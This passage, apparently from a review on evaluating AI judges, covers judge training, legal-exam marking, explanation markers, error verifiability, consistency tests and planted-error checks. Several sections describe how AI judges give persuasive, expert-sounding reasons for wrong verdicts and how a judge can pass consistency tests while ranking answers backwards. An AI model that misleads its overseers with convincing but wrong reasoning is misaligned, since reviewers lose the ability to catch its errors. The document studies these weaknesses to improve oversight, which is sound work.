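| Reasons that cite concrete evidence | 93.6% | 45.4% | 98.7% |

Training a judge on verdicts alone made its reasons worse. It learned to agree with the experts' verdicts about as well as a judge trained on both verdicts and reasons, but it wrote more vague remarks such as "Response B is more detailed". A screen for vague reasons would therefore have flagged more of this judge's verdicts as its agreement with the experts improved.

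The vague reasons may still have been a sign of weaker performance on unfamiliar material. On JudgeBench, a difficult set of comparisons that neither method used for training, the larger of two models scored 82.0% after training on verdicts and reasons and 75.7% after training on verdicts alone. The judge trained on verdicts alone may have learned shortcuts that failed on harder questions. Alternatively, a model may learn more from several expert points per comparison than from a single right-or-wrong signal.

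Wang and colleagues also tried adding the two scores instead of multiplying them. With 80% of the weight on reasons, the resulting judge was slightly more accurate on average across JudgeBench and a second benchmark than the judge trained on the product (85.5% against 84.6%). But its reasons contradicted its verdict in 16.5% of cases, compared with 0.9% for the other judge. The judge with more contradictions was therefore not less accurate overall, though the verdicts its reasons contradicted may have been wrong more often.

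Multiplication is safer if people will read the reasons. Even so, training a judge to write what an expert would write could make its mistakes harder to spot, because it may also learn to give expert-sounding reasons for wrong verdicts.

### An exam marked by examiners and by GPT-4o

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) shows the reasons an AI judge can give for badly wrong verdicts. Poland's National Appeal Chamber settles disputes over public contracts, and its entrance exam requires candidates to write a judgment on a case. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a smaller Polish model, each wrote one. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the judgments, and GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis.

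| Paper by | Committee: total out of 100 | GPT-4o: total out of 100 | Committee: use of law, out of 30 | GPT-4o: use of law, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so GPT-4o would have passed three papers that the committee failed. It also gave them similar scores, while the committee scored Bielik's far below the others.

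GPT-4o had to list the faults that justified each score. On the use of law in Claude's paper, it wrote that some provisions were not fully explained, "though correctly referenced". The committee said that Claude had misapplied several provisions and cited articles that do not exist. A reviewer with a copy of the statute could have found the false citations.

Bielik's paper relied on Article 107(3), which concerns a ban on adding to documents. The correct analysis rested on Article 107(2), under which the buyer should have asked the bidder for the missing material. GPT-4o noticed the wrong paragraph but called it "a minor discrepancy" and deducted two points. The committee concluded that Bielik had misidentified the central legal issue and gave the paper no points for its use of law. GPT-4o had found the error but badly underestimated its importance. Checking only whether GPT-4o had described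 the paper accurately would not have revealed this problem.

Most of GPT-4o's other comments, such as suggestions for clearer sections, more detailed analysis and shorter sentences, would fit almost any paper. None of its comments mentioned the size of the panel, although the answer key covered this and, according to the paper's discussion of its limitations, all three models had got it wrong. The comments also could not have lowered the scores, because the output format put the points for each criterion before the faults.

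A screen for generic comments might well have flagged all three sets of marks. But GPT-4o marked every paper wrongly, so we can't tell whether its comments on a correctly marked paper would have looked different, or estimate the screen's false-alarm rate. The study is also very small, with three papers from one exam and a single judge from 2024. The committee knew AI had written the papers, which may have made it stricter, though that is unlikely to explain a 77-point difference on Bielik's paper.

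### Reasons and accuracy in a forecasting tournament

Forecasts can be checked against what actually happened, without relying on experts' opinions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used known outcomes to test whether people's written reasons predict their accuracy. The data came from a 2011–2015 tournament, sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, in which people estimated the probability of political, economic and security events. The main analysis covered 55,463 forecasts with reasons of at least ten words.

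Karvetski and colleagues described sixty markers of good or bad reasoning and predicted how each would relate to accuracy before they ran the analysis. One marker, Statistical Reasoning, means using past cases or data. Another, Simplification Bias, means reducing a complex situation to a simple one. GPT-4o rated every marker as absent, partly present or clearly present. The researchers dropped ten markers that almost never appeared and used a statistical model to combine the rest into one score.

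They measured the accuracy of a forecast relative to other people's recent forecasts on the same question:

accuracy = (c − o)² − (p − o)².

Here p is the forecaster's probability, c is the median of the 11 preceding forecasts by other people, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a forecaster says 90% when the median is 70%. If the event happens, the result is 0.09 − 0.01, or +0.08. If it doesn't, the result is 0.49 − 0.81, or −0.32.

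The table shows how strongly accuracy correlated with the combined marker score and with a similar score based on older text-analysis tools.

| | Single forecasts | Forecasters, over a season |
|---|---|---|
| Sixty markers rated by GPT-4o | 0.19 | 0.51 |
| Older text-analysis tools | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The correlation is higher for forecasters partly because luck averages out over many questions. A sensible 10% forecast scores badly whenever the event happens, and analysing the reasons behind the forecast could not have predicted that.

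The first column applies to an operator who screens individual verdicts. With a correlation of 0.19, and assuming both scores follow a bell curve, a reviewer who flags the tenth of forecasts with the worst marker scores would flag about 17% of the least accurate tenth of forecasts and about 9% of the others. Random flagging would catch 10% of each. The markers therefore help, but the reviewer would still miss most of the worst forecasts.

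The real data are somewhat more favourable than the bell curve suggests, because the markers worked best at the bottom of the range. Karvetski and colleagues sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by marker score. Average accuracy rose from −0.13 in the lowest group to −0.04 in the third, but by only 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The pattern was similar for forecasters, though their accuracy kept improving further up the range. The markers are therefore better at finding people who are likely to do badly, which is the purpose of a screen, than at picking out the best.

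Some of the signal may come from the forecasts rather than the reasons, since GPT-4o's input included both. The Extreme Confidence marker had the largest negative weight for single forecasts, and GPT-4o's ratings of that marker might partly reflect probabilities close to 0% or 100%. A marker for whether the reasons matched the forecast had the largest positive weight.

This also complicates a comparison with human readers. Other forecasters had rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness without seeing the forecasts, which GPT-4o had seen. Their average ratings correlated at 0.07 with the accuracy of single forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the markers. The readers gave higher ratings to longer explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. In a later study with different questions and a different rating scale, readers' ratings correlated slightly more strongly with the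 accuracy of single forecasts than the markers did (0.19 compared with 0.16).

That later study is also the best evidence that the markers are not specific to one tournament. Karvetski and colleagues applied the weights from the old data unchanged, and the correlation for forecasters was 0.46, close to the original 0.51. GPT-4o's training data could have included some outcomes from the older tournament, but the later study's questions resolved in 2025, after that data ended.

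### From forecasters to AI judges

Unlike rationale consistency, the markers can be scored without knowing the right answer, so an operator could use them on new verdicts. But the forecasters were people, who write differently from AI judges. Half of their explanations had 35 words or fewer, and markers for bias and gut feeling were fairly common. An AI judge writes a tidy paragraph almost every time. The model in the experiment by Wang and colleagues already cited concrete evidence in 93.6% of its reasons before training. If nearly all of a judge's reasons get the same rating on a marker, that marker can't separate good verdicts from bad ones.

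The higher correlation for forecasters is even less likely to be useful, because it helps to identify which people to trust, and an operator often has a single AI judge that gives every verdict. An operator with several judges can compare them on gold items. Past accuracy was also the better guide in the tournament. Across seasons, it correlated at 0.70 with forecasters' current accuracy, compared with 0.55 for the markers.

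The markers might also not improve a panel of judges. Karvetski and colleagues tried removing the forecasts with the worst individual marker scores before combining the rest, and the median forecast hardly improved. A median already gives outliers little influence, and a majority vote among AI judges similarly limits them, so screening by the markers might discard mainly verdicts that the other judges would have outvoted.

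Using a language model to rate the markers also adds a second AI judge with its own faults. When GPT-4o rated the markers one at a time instead of all together, only 59.6% of its ratings stayed the same. An operator would have to keep the prompt fixed and retest the whole procedure after any change.

The approach would probably need new markers as well, since many of the existing ones, such as whether the forecaster considered timing, have little to do with grading an essay. Based on the failures above, one marker could be whether the reasons rely on layout, as o3-mini's did, or on the work's claims about itself. Another could be whether the comments would fit any paper, as most of GPT-4o's did on the Polish exam. The operator would fit the weights on one set of gold items and measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate on another. If the correlation were about 0.2, as it was for single forecasts,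 roughly 200 items in the second set would usually be enough to detect it, though measuring the two rates precisely would take more.

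## Whether a reader can spot a wrong judgement from its reasons

An operator could ask a colleague or a second AI model to read the reasons and flag verdicts that look wrong, instead of scoring the reasons against a list of markers. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested how well such readers do. The readers saw AI models' answers to maths and factual questions, each with the model's justification, rather than verdicts on someone else's work. The task is similar because in both cases the reader has to decide whether the reasons make the conclusion trustworthy.

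### Error verifiability

Zhu and colleagues define error verifiability as the degree to which a justification helps a reader tell whether an answer is right. To measure it, they first have a reader judge each answer without its justification. They sort the answers into four groups, by whether the answer was right and whether the reader judged it correctly. Then they record how often a reader who sees the justification judges the answers in each group correctly, and average the four shares:

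verifiability = (m + k + r + a) / 4.

Here m is the share of wrong answers that the reader first missed and now catches, and k is the share of wrong answers caught the first time that the reader still catches. For right answers, r is the share that the reader first rejected and now accepts, and a is the share that the reader accepted both times.

Because the groups have equal weight, a reader can't score well just by trusting a model that is usually right. A perfect reader scores 1. Someone who accepts every answer scores (0 + 0 + 1 + 1)/4, or 0.5. Someone who ignores the justifications and repeats their first verdicts also scores 0.5, from (0 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4.

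### Students and AI readers on maths problems

In the study, 19 undergraduates judged AI answers to competition-level maths problems. Half of the answers were wrong. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight others with a full justification, and had up to four minutes for each, without scratch paper or a calculator. Three small AI models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judged the same 40 answers, either immediately or after writing brief reasoning. The table shows how often the readers were right.

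| Reader | Answer only | Answer and justification |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| AI readers, immediate verdict | 55.0% | 84.8% |
| AI readers, reasoning first | 85.0% | 90.8% |

The students did slightly worse with the justifications, but the difference was only about four judgements out of roughly 145 in each condition. The data are also consistent with a benefit of 6 percentage points or a harm of 11. The published results give only overall accuracy, so we can't tell whether the justifications made students accept more wrong answers or reject more right ones.

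The students were also unusually capable readers. To qualify, they had to pass a test that included judging AI solutions, and they were right 84% of the time when they saw only the final answer. Most of them must have been solving the problems in their heads. A teacher without time to mark the work again might benefit more from the reasons, or might be easier to mislead.

The AI readers' jump from 55% to 85% is partly a result of how the researchers chose the problems, so it is weaker evidence that justifications help than it looks. They drew half of the 40 answers from those that AI readers had misjudged when they answered immediately. This almost guaranteed a score near 50% in that condition and made some improvement likely in any other. The last row of the table is a better guide. Readers that had already worked on the problem gained about 6 points from the justification, or 7 more correct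 judgements out of 120.

### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

Only AI readers judged the answers in the larger part of the study. The table shows results for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. One small model and two much stronger ones wrote the justifications.

| Readers' judgements with the justification | OLMo 2 7B | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers first missed, now caught | 48% | 5% | 7% |
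| Wrong answers first caught, still caught | 84% | 28% | 20% |
| Right answers first rejected, now accepted | 41% | 93% | 90% |
| Right answers first accepted, still accepted | 89% | over 99% | 99% |
| Verifiability | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Model's own accuracy on the questions | 56% | 83% | 72% |

The readers accepted nearly everything DeepSeek-V3 and Grok-4 wrote. The second row is the most worrying, because the readers had rejected these wrong answers without help, then accepted most of them after seeing the reasons. Some of that change may be because the readers could reason before their first verdict but had to give the second immediately. However, they judged OLMo's answers under the same conditions and still caught 84%.

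Zhu and colleagues conclude that current training makes models more persuasive without making their errors easier to detect. They point to Tulu 3.1, a small model they tested at several stages of training. On school arithmetic problems, readers caught 72% of the wrong answers they had first missed when the model had not yet been trained on preference verdicts, and 60% when it had. But the model's accuracy also rose from 66% to 82% between those stages, so the remaining mistakes were probably on harder problems. The stronger models' mistakes on MMLU may have been harder to spot for the same reason. To separate the effect of persuasive justifications from that of harder problems, readers would have to judge the same wrong answers with justifications by different models.

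Even when the verdict is the same, some models write more persuasive reasons than others. In *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions*, Elaraby, Litman and colleagues (2024) had nine models pick the better of two arguments on a controversial topic and explain their choice. They kept only the pairs on which all nine models agreed with the human label. Human annotators ranked Llama 2 70B's explanations as the most persuasive, ahead of GPT-4's. Explanations that also said why the other argument was weaker tended to persuade most, and changing the prompt could make explanations more persuasive. An operator who finds one judge's reasons more convincing than another's may therefore be noticing only a difference in style. The study included no wrong verdicts, so it doesn't show whether the same techniques would make a bad verdict more convincing.

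Explanations seem to mislead people too. Zhu and colleagues cite several experiments, by Bansal, Steyvers and others, in which AI explanations made people more likely to agree with an output whether or not it was correct.

### Automatic tests for empty reasons

Some reasons merely restate the verdict and give the reader no argument for it. One model in the study by Elaraby and colleagues had to choose between two arguments against compulsory flu vaccination, and its whole explanation was "argument 1 is more convincing than argument 2". Researchers have built automatic measures to detect such reasons.

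An early one was REV, which Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) introduced in *REV*. It compares a reason with an empty sentence that joins the question to the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the empty sentence is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." One model predicts the answer from the empty sentence b alone, and another predicts it from b and the reason r. If y is the answer, then

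REV = log P(y | r, b) − log P(y | b).

Suppose the probability of "refrigerator" is 0.80 with the empty sentence and 0.95 with a reason that adds that cold slows mould. The score is log(0.95/0.80), or about 0.17. A reason that repeats the empty sentence should score about 0, and one that supports a different answer should score below 0.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, showed that a reason could get a high REV score simply by giving away the answer. One of their yes-or-no questions was whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A useful reason states that he is a person and that people can ride horses, while an empty one is "The answer is True." RORA tries to discount the giveaway words in three steps:

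1. A small model learns to guess the answer from the reason alone, and the program marks the words it relies on.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer, so that they no longer reveal the right one.
3. An evaluation model learns to predict the answer from the question and all versions of the reason, with a penalty for relying on words that work in only some versions.

The table shows average scores on this set of yes-or-no questions, where a score is the improvement over a model that sees only the question. The two columns use different scales, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful.

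| Type of reason | REV | RORA |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | −0.038 | 0.115 |
| Relevant facts, then the answer | 0.145 | 0.119 |
| The answer alone | 0.147 | 0.038 |
| Question and answer joined in a sentence | −0.005 | 0.043 |

REV scored the bare answer above the relevant facts. It did much better on multiple-choice questions whose options changed each time, where a stated answer is harder to exploit. AI judges usually choose from a small fixed set of verdicts, such as MET and UNMET, which is closer to the case where REV failed. RORA's scores also matched human ratings better than REV's on the yes-or-no questions, with a correlation of 0.36 against 0.05.

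However, those raters were judging how much new information a reason added in support of a given answer, and a reason can add plenty in support of a wrong one. Chen and colleagues applied REV to explanations by two older models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, and found similar average scores for right and wrong answers. GPT-3 was right 77% of the time and LaMDA 59%, yet LaMDA's explanations scored slightly higher overall (0.99 against 0.92). Neither measure checks whether the reasons are true.

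These measures could flag a judge that writes only "Response B is better", although a simple prompt to another model might do the same without special training. They would miss most of the persuasive errors described above. Error verifiability is closer to what an operator needs because it measures how often readers catch wrong answers, but calculating it requires answers already known to be right or wrong.

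### The question put to the reader

A reader can also miss a problem because the operator asks the wrong question. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied AI explanations of requests that a set of formal rules had correctly denied, such as applications for public housing or permission to edit a document. The paper tested whether the requester could get a different decision by changing the facts that the explanation named.

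One family in the study had assets above the $100,000 limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to disqualify them. Gemma 4 12B explained only that their assets exceeded the limit, and named the right regulation. The explanation was true, but if the family reduced their assets and applied again, they would still be disqualified because of the home.

Arunkumar V calls an explanation valid if some change to the facts it names could reverse the decision, without changing what the person is asking for. Let C be the facts it names that the person may change, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the smallest sets of other facts that each suffice for the denial. The explanation is valid if

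C ∩ Rᵢ ≠ ∅ for every i.

In other words, it must include at least one fact from every set. The housing explanation fails because it includes the assets but nothing from the set that contains the home.

Three AI readers received the rules, the case and an explanation. They rated from 1 to 5 whether the explanation's reasons were true, whether changing exactly the facts it named would get the request allowed, and how good it was overall. Each reader rated 2,800 explanations of denials that had several reasons. The results are AUROC scores, where AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen valid explanation gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen invalid one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect separation would give 1.

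| AI reader | Explanations rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC: true reasons | AUROC: would the change work? | AUROC: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Most invalid explanations did name a real reason for the denial, so the readers may have been right to give them high marks for true reasons. Asking whether the reasons were true couldn't reveal that another reason was missing, but asking about the outcome could, because the reader had to work out what would happen if the person followed the explanation.

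Qwen3.8 27B did worse on the outcome question than on overall quality, so before relying on a reader, an operator would need to test it on cases with known answers. The high scores for overall quality depend partly on question order, because readers rated quality just after considering the outcome. When GPT-6 Luna rated quality in a separate conversation, its AUROC on a sample of 700 explanations fell from 0.94 to 0.89.

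In grading, it could be useful to ask a similar question: what would the answer score if the student fixed the fault? The invented chemistry answer about potassium earned 3 of 4 points, losing 1 for leaving out shielding. Suppose a careless judge gave it 0 and wrote only that it didn't mention shielding. A teacher who checks only whether this is true will agree with the judge, but one who asks what the answer would score with shielding added will find that the reason accounts for only one of the four lost points. This might not work as well for essays, where the effect of fixing a fault is a matter of judgement. It would also miss a judge that invents a plausible reason for every point it deducts.

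### Readers that share the judge's blind spots

A second AI model can check the reasons cheaply, but it may have the same faults as the judge. If both favour long answers, the second model is unlikely to flag a reason that praises an answer for covering more points. Ba and colleagues gave a similar warning about panels of judges.

A person may be a more independent check. In the student experiment, AI readers and students who saw the justifications agreed on roughly 75% of judgements. We estimated this figure from the published agreement statistic by assuming that each accepted about half the answers. Two readers with their accuracy would agree about 72% of the time if their mistakes were unrelated, so the two kinds of reader seem to have made mostly different mistakes, at least on these maths problems. That is encouraging for an operator who combines them, but it doesn't show whether either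 kind shares the faults of the model that wrote the answers.

Arunkumar V checked for a related problem by leaving out each AI reader's ratings of explanations it had written itself. This changed no AUROC by more than 0.005. But those explanations were only 140 of the 2,800 each reader rated, so a reader could have been quite lenient towards its own work without changing the AUROC much. A more sensitive test would give the same wrong verdicts to the judge's own model and to unrelated readers, and compare how many each caught.

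### Reasons that point to something checkable

If readers fail because they can't tell which part of a convincing explanation is wrong, the judge could point them to passages they can check. Zhu and colleagues cite Fok and Weld's argument that explanations rarely improve people's decisions because they don't help people verify the AI's answer. Zhu and colleagues also rewrote the justifications of three small models in several ways, without changing the answers, and measured the effect on AI readers. The results support the idea that readers need more information, not just clearer writing.

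| Change to the justification | Effect on verifiability, maths | Effect on verifiability, factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered steps, formal wording or simpler wording | −0.080 to +0.030 | −0.014 to +0.043 |
| Doubts added after comparison with other answers | +0.024 to +0.083 | −0.069 to +0.036 |
| A fact-checker's notes beside doubtful claims | Not tested | +0.026 to +0.086 |

Making the justifications sound less certain also helped little, usually by less than 0.02. The models' confidence did not reliably indicate which answers were wrong, so hedging only the justifications for the least confident answers was no better than hedging all of them. These results may not apply to people. Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Zhou and colleagues in which more readable formats did help people find errors.

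The second method gives a model several other answers to the same question. The model looks for disagreements and rewrites the justification to show which steps are doubtful. This worked for maths, where a faulty calculation often conflicts with the other answers, but it did not work reliably for factual questions.

For factual questions, the researchers had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, check every claim in the justification. A rewriting model then put a note beside each claim that was false or that the fact-checker couldn't verify. With these notes, readers caught 51% of previously missed wrong answers on MMLU for one of the three models, up from 29%. They accepted right answers about as often as before, so the improvement did not come from rejecting answers indiscriminately.

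This is the closest the study comes to testing reasons that point to checkable passages, but the notes also included the verdict that a claim was wrong, so a reader could have used them without checking anything. An operator with a fact-checker that good might do better to have it judge the answer directly. Mistaken notes could also do harm, as the false expert reviews did to the judges that Brown and colleagues tested.

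When a judge quotes the student's work, the reader can check the judge's claim without relying on another model's opinion. The evidence that this helps is weaker, because neither the experiment by Kumar and colleagues nor the two-stage crowd task isolated the effect of pointing to the source text.

The housing explanation also shows that a checkable reason can mislead, because anyone who looked up the regulation it named would have found that the asset limit was real. The operator can help prevent omissions like this by asking for every reason instead of the main one. In Arunkumar V's experiment, adding that instruction raised the share of valid explanations from 23% to 84% for Gemma 3 12B, the model that gained most. But when a denial had four or more independent reasons, only 43% of the small models' explanations were valid, even after the models had been told to name every rule.

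## Consistency tests and planted errors for AI judges

An operator can also check an AI judge without reading its reasons, either by looking for contradictions between verdicts that ought to match (a consistency test) or by planting errors in the work it judges and seeing whether it catches them. Asking for reasons is worthwhile only if it works better than these tests or adds to what they find.

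### Five consistency tests

| Test | What the operator does | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated grading | Submits the same essay twice | It scores 7, then 5 |
| Order swap | Shows the same two answers in reverse | The judge picks whichever comes first |
| Rewording | Changes "rate" to "assess" in the instructions | The score falls from 4 to 3 |
| Scores against choices | Has the judge score two answers, then choose between them | A scores 8 and B scores 6, but the judge chooses B |
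| Transitivity | Has the judge compare three answers in pairs | It prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A |

A contradiction doesn't show which verdict is wrong, and it may matter little if the answers are almost equally good. Repeated grading also shows how many verdicts change by chance, which is the baseline for the other tests.

### Order swaps and transitivity

Feng and colleagues built Sage, a set of tests that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares all 15 pairs of answers in both orders. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. The table shows how often the two orders gave conflicting results, including a win in one order and a tie in the other.

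| Judge | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human raters | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The paper's abstract says that both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, but the full results support this only for Gemini. The human figures in the last row are not directly comparable with the others because different people judged the two orders. They show how often two people disagreed, while the other rows show how often the same judge gave conflicting judgements.

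Sage also measures transitivity by counting how many of the 30 verdicts on a question would have to change to produce a ranking without contradictions. The average for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the hard version was 4.08. Conflicting verdicts on the same pair account for 3.75 of those changes, because 25% of the 15 pairs had such conflicts and each needs at least one change. That leaves about 0.33 changes per question for cycles such as A over B, B over C and C over A. For GPT-5-Chat, the remainder is 0.16. These remainders may understate the number of cycles, because one can settle each conflicting pair in whichever direction avoids a cycle. Even so, an operator who already swaps the order would probably learn little more from a transitivity test.

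Among the 13 AI judges, those with more order conflicts also made more errors on a benchmark with known answers (rank correlation 0.89), so Sage can help an operator choose a judge. But because this correlation is across judges, it doesn't show how well an order conflict predicts that a particular verdict is wrong.

Asking for reasons also affected consistency. The judges normally explained each comparison before giving a verdict. When Feng and colleagues asked for the verdict alone, most judges became less consistent on the easy version. Results on the hard version were mixed. Qwen3-30B became much less consistent, while DeepSeek-V3 held steady or improved.

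### Scores that contradict choices

*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores a judge gave two answers with its choice between them. It counted a conflict if the scores and the choice favoured different answers, or if one was a tie and the other was not. Llama 3.1 70B had conflicts on 23.3% of pairs and GPT-4o on 28.0%. Some of these conflicts are harmless, because two answers can both deserve a 4 on a five-point scale even though one is slightly better.

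Sage also tests whether a judge's scores agree with its choices between paired answers, and this test ranks the judges differently from the order swap. GPT-5-Chat's scores and choices agreed on 77.7% of easy pairs and 41.5% of hard ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the fewest order conflicts, but its scores and choices agreed on only 68.5% of easy pairs and 32.5% of hard ones. An operator who uses both scores and comparisons would need to run both tests.

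The other measure in *TrustJudge* is the share of sets of four or five answers in which the judge's choices contain a contradiction. For GPT-4o, it was 11.7% for sets of four and 24.3% for sets of five, which have more opportunities for a contradiction. Most of the contradictions involved ties, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. A careful judge could easily produce that pattern. For example, if the answers deserve 7.0, 6.6 and 6.2, and the judge calls any gap below 0.5 a tie, it will call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but correctly prefer A to C.

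The proposed remedy uses the probabilities the judge assigns to the possible verdicts. For scores, the judge uses a 100-point scale and the operator averages the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For choices, the operator adds up each outcome's probability over the two orders. Suppose the probabilities of A, B and a tie are 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 in one order, and 0.30, 0.60 and 0.10 in the other. The usual procedure records a tie because the two verdicts differ. The sums are 0.85, 0.95 and 0.20, so the new procedure picks B.

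| | Llama 3.1 70B: before | After | GPT-4o: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores that conflict with choices | 23.3% | 14.9% | 28.0% | 22.6% |
| Sets of five with a contradiction | 15.2% | 4.4% | 24.3% | 6.0% |
| Choices that match the reference label | 80.4% | 81.6% | 78.7% | 81.5% |

Contradictory sets became over 70% less common, but accuracy rose by only 1 to 3 percentage points, so most of the wrong choices evidently had little to do with the contradictions. The remedy can also hide a useful warning. In the example, B wins narrowly, and an operator who sees only the final choice won't know that the order had changed the verdict. Reporting the margin between the two sums as well would preserve that information.

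### Unstable judges and judges that differ from people

A judge can disagree with people because its scores are unstable, or because it consistently values different things. Choi and colleagues separate these problems with item response theory, a method from educational testing that distinguishes a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their version, each piece of work takes the place of a student, and each wording of the judge's instructions takes the place of an exam question. The probability that work of quality θ scores at least k is

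P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ))).

Here βₖ is the quality at which the work has an even chance of scoring k or more, and α is how sharply the wording separates better work from worse. If the work's quality θ is 1 and βₖ is 0.5, the probability of scoring k or more is 73% when α is 2, but only 56% when α is 0.5. Each piece of work has one θ, while every wording has its own α and β, so the model can attribute a change in scores to the wording.

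The researchers tested seven judges on 20 criteria for summaries, dialogues, chatbot answers and images. They used four wordings: the original and the versions with typing errors, line breaks and synonyms. A judge had to pass two checks on each criterion:

- **Stability across wordings:** Among works with the same score, the spread of estimated quality should be similar for every wording. The researchers allowed a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of up to 0.10.
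- **Reliability:** At least 70% of the variation in estimated quality should reflect differences between the works, with the rest due to estimation error.

By our count of the published results, only 15 of the 140 combinations of judge and criterion passed both checks, and none of those involved images. The researchers chose the first cut-off themselves, and four wordings give only a rough estimate, so the exact number means little.

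The image judges differed most clearly from people. Their scores had almost no correlation with human scores, while the correlations for text were between 0.2 and 0.5. The image judges were sensitive to wording, but they had the highest reliability scores, at 0.80 to 0.96. Choi and colleagues suggest that they may be assessing something other than what people assess. Repeating the same prompt would not have exposed this difference from people.

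More detailed instructions often made judges more stable. When GPT-4o rated how natural a dialogue was, its variation across wordings fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when it also had to reason step by step. But adding step-by-step reasoning to the detailed instructions made GPT-4o-mini less stable on all five dialogue criteria. For naturalness, its variation rose from 0.21 to 0.47. As with Sage, asking for reasoning improved some judges and made others worse.

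In the summary of the conference version, Choi and colleagues recommend detailed instructions for unstable judges and a different rating scale for judges that rate quality differently from people. The evidence for the second recommendation is weaker, because their main experiment with rating scales measured stability and reliability but not agreement with people.

### AI judges and bar examiners

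*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) compared AI judges with three trained examiners on a mock Thai bar exam. The examiners and 26 AI judges gave marks out of 10 to the same 15 answers, five for each of three questions. All of them had the official grading rules and a model answer.

Three of the AI judges marked every answer three more times, with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Each judge's agreement with itself was 0.998 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro, so even this setting did not make every judge fully repeatable. The next table shows the agreement within each group.

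| | Three examiners | Three AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Questions 1 and 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Question 2 | −0.34 | 0.68 |
| All questions | 0.36 | 0.77 |

The AI judges look more reliable overall only because of one question. Three students reached the right conclusion on question 2 without citing a decisive section of the law, and the grading rules did not specify how many points to deduct for this omission. One examiner gave the answers 1, 1 and 2 out of 10, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8. The three AI judges gave them between 5.5 and 7.

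Of the 26 AI judges, 22 gave these answers scores close to the two lenient examiners' scores, and none consistently matched the strict examiner. The judges' agreement could easily have led an operator to think the rules were clear. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the examiners' overall agreement runs from −0.09 to 0.71. Still, the example shows that a panel of AI judges can agree on a question that divides experts.

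### A judge that passes every test

Suppose a judge scores answers by length alone, giving one point for every 20 words. It receives three invented answers to the question "What causes the seasons?"

| Answer | Explanation | Words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The Earth's changing distance from the Sun (wrong) | 180 | 9 |
| B | Partly distance, partly the tilt of the Earth's axis | 120 | 6 |
| C | The tilt of the Earth's axis (right) | 60 | 3 |

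A judge can be consistent and still rank answers exactly backwards. It might give the same scores every time, however the operator words the instructions, and prefer A to B, B to C and A to C, whichever answer in each pair comes first. If its choices also always matched its scores, it would have no contradictions on Sage or on either measure in *TrustJudge*.

Consistency tests can show that a judge is unreliable, but passing them is no evidence that it used the criteria. A judge could pass by scoring each answer on any fixed feature, such as the number of headings or how confident the answer sounds. If it always prefers the answer with the higher score, its preferences cannot form a cycle, and the order in which it sees the answers cannot affect its choice.

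### Planting errors

A planted error can expose the length judge. The operator replaces the correct cause in answer C with a wrong one, keeping the word count the same. The score should fall, but the length judge still gives 3. If the operator deleted the key sentence instead, the length judge would lower the score only because the answer was shorter, and would appear to have caught the error. The reverse test is to add padding without new information, as Zheng and colleagues did with repeated lists, and check that the score doesn't rise.

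Doddapaneni and colleagues tested AI judges with planted errors in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024). They altered AI-written answers in ways that clearly lowered their quality, and found that the judges often failed to detect the drop.

Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, planted a more specific error, a citation to a document that a newer one had replaced. They used 48 such replacements from the index of RFCs, the technical documents that define many internet standards. The judge saw a question, an answer that cited one document, and the titles, dates and abstracts of both the older and newer documents. The researchers removed any sentence in the abstracts that revealed the replacement.

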